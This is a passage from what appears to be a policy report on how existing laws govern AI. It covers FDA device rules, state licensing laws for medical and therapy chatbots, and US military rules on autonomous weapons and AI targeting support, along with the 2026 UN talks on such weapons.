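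They read the original texts of laws, official guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and legislative proposals, and recorded the individual provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision. The data run to 30 July 2026.

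Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had them in all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

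These countries therefore usually regulate AI through existing authorities and according to particular uses. Where binding duties exist, they fall mostly on deployers, buyers, online platforms and firms that already had a regulator. The counts measure how common this pattern is but not how well it works, since an unenforced clause counts as much as one that has stopped a product. The study is also a working paper, and its four areas are based on the risks of the model, so it may miss ordinary medical or banking rules that apply to AI without mentioning it.

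Schwab and colleagues object that a rule that addresses only conduct can't be enforced until harm has occurred. Developers determine during training whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, and every product built on the model inherits that ability. Anton Leicht, whose work they discuss, argues that states with little power over American developers can achieve more by governing deployment.

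Which of them is right depends on the harm. A health regulator can watch how a triage tool performs in ten hospitals and withdraw it if patients come to harm. It has no comparable way to limit a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, because somebody could use that ability without buying a regulated product.

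## Health care: device approval, clinical licensing and consumer chatbots

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. State licensing boards, hospitals, insurers and courts can also block the use of a model in patient care. But none of these bodies reviews a general chatbot before the public starts asking it about symptoms.

| Who can intervene | What they examine | How a general chatbot avoids the check |
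|---|---|---|
| FDA | Whether a product with a medical purpose is safe and effective | Its developer claims no medical purpose |
| State licensing boards | The training and conduct of people who treat patients | It offers its answers as information, and no licensed person takes part |
| Hospitals | The accuracy, privacy and cost of the tools they buy | Patients and staff open their own accounts |
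| Insurers | Whether a service deserves payment | Users pay for it themselves or use a free version |
| Courts in malpractice cases | Whether a clinician gave competent care | No clinician gave any, so an injured user must sue the developer on other grounds |

### When software becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device if the company supplying it intends it for a medical purpose. The legal definition, reproduced in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its cure, treatment or prevention. The agency infers the intention largely from what the company claims. An app marketed as helping people manage stress is a wellness product, but the same app is a device if the company claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

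Under the guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products. A product falls outside this policy if its advertising, interface or functions include treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action. A product may still suggest that a user with an unusual reading see a professional, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A product can qualify without anyone having shown that it is safe or effective.

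A general chatbot fits this policy badly because users can easily get it to name diseases and suggest treatments. Its developer relies instead on the product as a whole not being intended for medical use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview.

Congress created a separate exemption for clinicians' software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's notes, and it must support a health professional's decisions about care. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they are not expected to rely mainly on the software.

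A tool that reads an emergency patient's notes and suggests three diagnoses to the doctor, with the relevant guidelines, could therefore be exempt. It would lose the exemption if it also interpreted the patient's X-ray or sent its suggestions directly to the patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

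The fourth condition is difficult to apply to a language model. The model can explain a recommendation convincingly, but the explanation need not reflect how it produced the recommendation. The doctor can check the cited guideline, but this takes time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Doctors who saw some recommendations with deliberate errors averaged 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those who saw only correct ones. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that the chance to review a recommendation is weak protection when doctors do not expect an error.

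The FDA relaxed its approach to clinicians' software on the same day as its wellness policy. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics had complained that the previous guidance, from 2022, added conditions not in the statute.

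Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented both revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued both without seeking public comment. The practical change may be modest. Cooley calls the revision of the clinicians' guidance incremental, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA still regulates AI that counts as a device in the same way as before.

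### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative model

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. The statement came after the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026.

UpDoc said in June 2026 that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk to large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA had cleared the company's diabetes app on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

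The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc's app, which is a much narrower product than an AI doctor. A clinician enters a patient's insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. UpDoc did not need a clinical trial, because the 510(k) route requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case another insulin program called d-Nav. UpDoc submitted software documentation and tests showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

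The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose, which may account for the conflicting claims. The FDA's discussion paper defines a generative device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and officials may regard UpDoc's conversation as just a way to enter data.

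The conversation still affects safety. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, identifies the main risk as the model extracting the wrong facts. If a patient reports a dangerously low glucose reading of 50 and the model records 150, the fixed algorithm may correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading.

Several products that would use generative AI more fully are on their way to FDA review. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Harrison.ai, which also develops report-drafting software, announced in late November that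 it had received the same status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

### Approving changes in advance

Device review traditionally assumes that a product stays much the same after approval. Software changes often, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

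UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new languages, newly approved insulins and other ways of entering data. Each update must pass all the automated tests. The dose calculation must always give the same dose for the same inputs, and data from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have typed in.

A general-purpose model could hardly meet these conditions, because its answers vary and a new version can behave differently on questions nobody thought to test. A firm that builds a device on a hosted model also depends on the developer to keep the tested version available. Although an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once released, it can make a particular medical product more predictable, because the firm can keep an unchanged copy for as long as it needs.

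### The FDA's discussion paper and early access for patients

The FDA (2026) asked for public comment on these problems on 18 August. Its discussion paper considers grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that only displays a risk score would be at the low end of the scale and a tool that prescribes drugs by itself at the high end, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

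The paper also suggests assessing a generative device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, since nobody can test every possible question. The device would take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. This is more practical than listing every output, but a model can pass the same examination as a doctor and still fail to ask a frightened patient the right question, because it hasn't spent years with patients under supervision.

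The FDA proposes a confidential file that a model's developer could submit directly to the agency when another company builds a device on its model. Drug regulators already use similar files when a capsule maker does not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company. But submission would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medical devices may not think it worth the effort.

The most consequential suggestion is to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards were looser than they should be. She said suppliers are responsible for keeping their products working well but do not always do so. Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if someone collects the results and can remove the product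 if those results are bad.

In the paper, the FDA also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive. If the FDA concluded that it does not, companies would find it harder to avoid review through careful wording. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). However, National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and changes no current requirement.

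A separate pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), already allows some devices to reach patients before authorisation. The FDA can agree not to enforce its premarket rules while a company collects data from real patients. The company must share the data and later apply for authorisation. Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026) describes plans for about 40 manufacturers in four areas, including diabetes and behavioural health. Companies may also ask for relief from informed consent obligations, which would remove a protection patients in medical research normally have.

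The FDA (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July. Limbic, a mental health company, joined later. In its service, Unpacked, an AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to older Americans with depression or anxiety. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment. Limbic planned to start on 27 August, although, according to Steptoe, the FDA had never authorised an AI device for mental health.

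Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has run a different kind of trial, AI Airlock, since 2024. Companies and regulators work together on problems that existing rules do not cover well, such as how to detect invented findings when a language model drafts a radiology report. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. AI Airlock therefore mainly improves the evidence before wider use, whereas TEMPO collects much of the evidence during use. Patients in TEMPO get useful products sooner but bear more of the risk that a product is harmful.

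### What states allow

American states license doctors and therapists, and generally forbid anyone else to practise these professions. These laws were written for people, and they work well against someone who opens a medical practice without a licence. It is less clear when a chatbot's answer amounts to practising medicine, or whom a licensing board should discipline for it.

Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work and, under stricter conditions, for support such as keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. On its face, the act would forbid Limbic's telephone sessions even with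 a clinician supervising, and the FDA's promise not to enforce federal rules would not change that.

The act has less effect on general chatbots because it mainly targets services offered as therapy. Someone in Chicago can still tell a chatbot about their depression, and the developer can say that it never offered therapy. According to a study cited at an FDA advisory meeting, nearly a quarter of people who use language models have used one for mental health.

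Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has banned AI products from using titles, phrases or design features that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce it against developers and deployers. The law addresses a real problem, since some chatbots had claimed to be therapists. But it regulates only how a product presents itself, so a chatbot that clearly identifies itself as software may still give the same advice.

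Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Utah's AI office can suspend certain state rules for a company that accepts agreed safeguards. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone.

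Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and patients who run out may stop taking it. Reviewing early cases can reveal frequent mistakes but is unlikely to catch rare ones. If the system makes a dangerous error in one renewal in 1,000, there is about a 78 per cent chance that 250 cases will contain no such error. Utah therefore also needs to follow patients after the doctors stop reviewing renewals.

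### Hospitals, insurers and malpractice

Hospitals often have to judge AI tools that no regulator has examined. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative products stay just outside the FDA's rules by handling administrative work, and that many companies will keep to such work until the agency explains what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Hospitals can therefore end up using a tool that writes discharge summaries but has not been reviewed by the FDA.

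Owens said that large academic hospitals examine such tools closely themselves. A small rural hospital may have nobody with the time or training to do so. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in 2025, but it is voluntary.

Insurers can affect how quickly a product spreads by deciding whether to pay for it. In July 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, launched a payment model called ACCESS, which rewards providers for measurable improvements in chronic conditions. Companies in TEMPO can supply unauthorised devices for care under this model. The government is waiving a pre-sale check on these products while helping to create a market for them. Paying for results at least gives providers a reason to drop a tool that does not work.

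Malpractice law encourages clinicians to be cautious about using AI. Doctors may be liable if they follow a model's bad advice and a patient is injured, but they usually risk little by ignoring its good advice, as long as competent doctors still work without such tools. If AI becomes a normal part of good care, however, failing to use it could count as negligence. McGuireWoods advises providers to check whether their malpractice insurance covers clinical AI and how their contracts divide liability with the supplier.

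### OpenAI's health terms and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI added a clause on licensed medical advice to its usage policy on 29 October 2025. Some news outlets took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, denied that anything had changed and said ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information.

Ten weeks later, on 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. The company said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The next day it announced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals.

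The clause is technically consistent with the launch, because it puts responsibility on customers who build advice tools for other people, while OpenAI presents its own product as a source of information. But a user who connects blood test results and asks what they mean will get an answer about their own body, however OpenAI describes the product. OpenAI's disclaimer does more to keep ChatGPT Health outside the definition of a medical device than to change how people use it.

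The law thus gives suppliers an incentive to claim less for their products. UpDoc declared a medical purpose, limited its software to one group of patients and submitted it for review. ChatGPT Health covers almost any condition and had no comparable review before launch. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to build a better product for the 230 million users who ask about health each week instead of turning them away. Its safety argument also favours building one, since people who will ask anyway are better off with a product designed for the purpose.

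### Harm from early use and harm from delay

Whether that argument holds depends on how well people do with a chatbot's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three models, assigned at random, or any source they would normally use.

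When tested without human users, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. They often left out important details and did not always recognise the correct suggestion among several. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. Participants were also imagining an illness, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

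In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a product designed for health questions. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances to obtain 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised typical emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of its answers to emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. The researchers chose difficult cases, so this is not the error rate for ordinary users.

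GPT-4o did much better as an assistant to clinicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which read the electronic record as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal to indicate how serious any possible mistake was, but the clinician made the final decision. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

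The study, whose authors included OpenAI staff, found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes between the two groups. Fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients, but many people who visit a clinic recover even after a mistake. Penda also coached its staff to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might gain less.

The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that the same model can be useful to a clinician and of little help to a patient alone. AI Consult worked from a clinician's record, and someone with medical training judged its answer. This supports treating the two uses differently. In American law, the exemption for clinicians' software requires a professional, but a general chatbot can reach patients without one, so the law places fewer checks on the use that this evidence suggests is riskier.

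Delaying deployment can also harm patients. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. At that rate, if a regulator had held it back for ten months, the time in which the FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug, about 18,000 visits would have included an avoidable diagnostic error. The harm is probably greater where clinicians are scarce and have no colleague to ask. By contrast, Bean's results imply that withholding the 2024 chatbots from the public would have made little difference to accuracy, since people did as well with their usual sources.

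A limited trial can reduce both kinds of harm. Suppose a clinic network does not know whether a new tool will prevent 1,800 errors a month or cause as many, and gives it to half its clinicians for six months. If the tool works, the other half's patients suffer 5,400 errors it could have prevented. If the tool is harmful, those patients avoid 5,400 errors it would have caused, and comparing the two groups can reveal the problem. Giving the tool to everyone at once would remove that comparison, and the harm might continue for much longer.

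Consumer chatbots rarely get such a test because their developers seldom learn what happened to the patient. ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records, could supply that information if users agreed and OpenAI let independent researchers study the results.

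## Armed forces: the rules on military use of AI

No outside agency approves military software the way the FDA approves medical devices. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and officers don't need a professional board's permission to consult a language model. Once a military has a model, the main limits on its use are the law of war, its government's treaties and its own internal rules. The American rules are strict about weapons that attack without a human decision, but much looser about software that advises commanders. Most of these rules are department policy rather than statute, so the Pentagon can waive or rewrite them without a vote in Congress.

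### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

The central US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous.

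The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version didn't either. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both complained that neither version explains what level of judgement is appropriate.

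The wording is vague because the time available for a decision varies widely. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its crew can decide only when to switch it on. The planners of a bombing raid may have days, and a fixed rule written for them would make the gun useless. But the vagueness also allows a commander to argue that a careful decision to launch a drone was enough judgement, even if nobody looked at the target it chose.

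An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A later version needs a new review if substantial changes to its algorithms, targets or operating conditions take it beyond the original approval.

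The weapons exempt from senior review include all semi-autonomous weapons. They also include autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Hacking is one of the things language models do best, but a model that broke into an enemy's network and chose its own targets there would need no approval under these rules.

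The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticised as a loophole. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposal had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers.

Congress has responded with reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Congress can use this information to refuse funding for a weapon it dislikes, but none of the three acts lets it veto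 a particular weapon.

### Legal review and testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own rules require a similar review, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

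Under Article 36, the state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. Like medical device review, this process works best for products that stay the same after approval, but an update can change what a model recognises as a tank. It is also debatable whether advisory software counts as a "means or method of warfare", and a government that thinks it does not could install a program that ranks targets without reviewing it.

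Directive 3000.09 requires tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and will break off or ask an operator if it cannot. That confidence is difficult to establish for rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If a developer then replaces the model inside the weapon, the testers may have to start again.

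### What changed in 2026

On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum telling staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It asks suppliers to make new models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, with no exception for models used in weapons.

The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On a literal reading, this lets the board waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. The board could cut duplicate paperwork without reducing testing, but it reports to leaders who measure success partly by speed of deployment.

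Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under these terms, the developer's usage policy no longer limits what the military may do with a model. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then have to meet only the general legal standard for the use of force. Officers would still have to follow department policy, but the contract gives the developer no say if the Pentagon changes that policy, and some developers objected for this reason.

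On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

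Opinions of the memorandum differ. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the autonomous weapons policy under President Biden, sees more continuity than change because commanders remain accountable, but he doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum. His co-author, Vinh Nguyen, wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law so that the Pentagon can't change them on its own.

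NSPM-11 removed one set of limits by rescinding Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Guidance issued with the memorandum had barred agencies from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. This was one of the few American rules about advice given to officers rather than about weapons.

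On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic and autonomous systems for all the services. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the team preparing it will design a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported further deadlines on 2 December.

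In October the Senate committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 provided for a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. The House had not adopted the idea. An organisation that both promotes and tests a weapon would have less reason to look for faults, unless the Pentagon's independent test office kept its role.

### One model, three uses

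The table follows a single language model through three military uses.

| Use | Status under Directive 3000.09 | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting supply orders | Outside the directive, because the system is not a weapon | Ordinary security approval for software |
| Ranking possible targets for an officer | Outside if it runs on a staff computer; semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon | On a staff computer, security approval and any tests the command requires; in a weapon, legal review and weapons testing but no senior review |
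| Directing a weapon without further human input | Autonomous weapon | Legal review, weapons testing, and senior review before development and before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |

The supply clerk faces roughly the same rules that any careful company would impose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that bars the Pentagon's software developers from entering non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's systems. A person must also check AI-written code that affects safety or security. An error in a supply order can be serious, for instance if a unit gets the wrong ammunition, but someone usually has time to notice it.

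The rules match the danger least closely in target ranking. A model reads intelligence reports and ranks 50 buildings by importance, an officer picks one from the top of the list, and a pilot bombs it. The model has not selected a target in the legal sense, and it has no connection to the bomb. Engineers could even build the ranking function into the weapon itself, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows the software to identify and prioritise targets, provided an operator keeps control over the choice.

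That control may be slight. Suppose a team of analysts has 60 working hours a day to check proposed targets. With 20 proposals, they can spend three hours on each. If a model lets them produce 400, they have the same formal authority but only nine minutes for each, and they may be less likely to notice that a building has become a clinic. The Pakistani doctors who made more mistakes after seeing faulty AI advice were not working in combat, and they also had full authority to reject the advice.

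The main rules here are the law of war, which requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and the military's own targeting doctrine. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the new text, whereas humans initiate them now. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true because the passage on AI initiating actions concerns future systems.

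Turning the ranking tool into an autonomous weapon could take little engineering. If a programmer makes the tool send the first item on its list straight to an armed drone, the officer no longer makes the choice and the strictest reviews apply. But the service that owns the system makes and documents the initial finding that a weapon is exempt, so whether the reviews take place depends on that service. A service in a hurry could keep a button for the officer to press and call the weapon semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) presents the disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. Better definitions would help settle whether a weapon with such a button is semi-autonomous, but they would not help with a ranking program that was never part of a weapon.

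### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

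The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

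The main military powers have different objections. The United States prefers voluntary standards and argues that the law of war already applies to these weapons. Russia also says that existing law is enough, but it was more obstructive in Geneva, where its complaints about procedure forced the cancellation of some official sessions, diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua.

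China has said for years that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But in a 2022 proposal, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop once it is running, that kills indiscriminately, and that can learn beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still field a drone that chooses its own targets but that people can switch off.

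States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. That treaty has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same problems. It would also do little about AI that gives an officer a list of targets, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

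### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have made promises without a treaty. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. Under it, states should test systems, train users and keep the ability to switch the systems off. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

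A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support from the two leading AI powers. The United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the text agreed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

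These declarations have no inspectors or penalties, so they mostly bind states that would have been careful anyway. An officer or official who wants to insist on a test can still cite them as a promise the government has made. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is narrower than any of the declarations, but it has the support of the two governments whose restraint matters most to each other.

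### The argument from an adversary's progress

The military case against restraint begins with speed. Software can read sensor data and propose a response faster than a staff can, and a drone that needs a human decision becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. If only one side accepts these limits, soldiers on that side will die because it responds more slowly. For the same reason, the revised targeting doctrine warns that enemies' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The war in Ukraine makes this warning more credible. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites estimates that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties there.

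Delay can also lead to civilian deaths if a better system would have distinguished a school from a barracks. The argument against delay is strongest for tasks that must be done in seconds, such as stopping a missile, and the directive already exempts many defensive weapons of that kind. It is much weaker for a list of buildings that planners will study for a week, because another month of testing would rarely change the outcome of a battle.

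One reply is that an unreliable weapon endangers the side that uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, expects AI to pick targets one day, but said that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). On this view, testing is part of military strength, because commanders tend not to use weapons they don't trust.

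The other reply is that enemies have sometimes kept to mutual limits. Two agreements, one on lasers and one on submarines, help show when they have done so.

#### Blinding lasers, 1995

In the mid-1990s a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army was developing a laser weapon that could do the same. In October 1995 the parties to the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's weapon that month. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the ban, and no state is known to have used such weapons widely in war since.

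In this case the adversary did wait, although both sides had the technology. Few soldiers died for lack of the weapon, because they had other ways to stop an enemy, and the ban protected each army's own troops from being blinded. Reliability was only a minor factor. The ban forbade one use of lasers, which armies still use to measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons would similarly forbid one use of a technology that has many.

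#### Submarines, 1936

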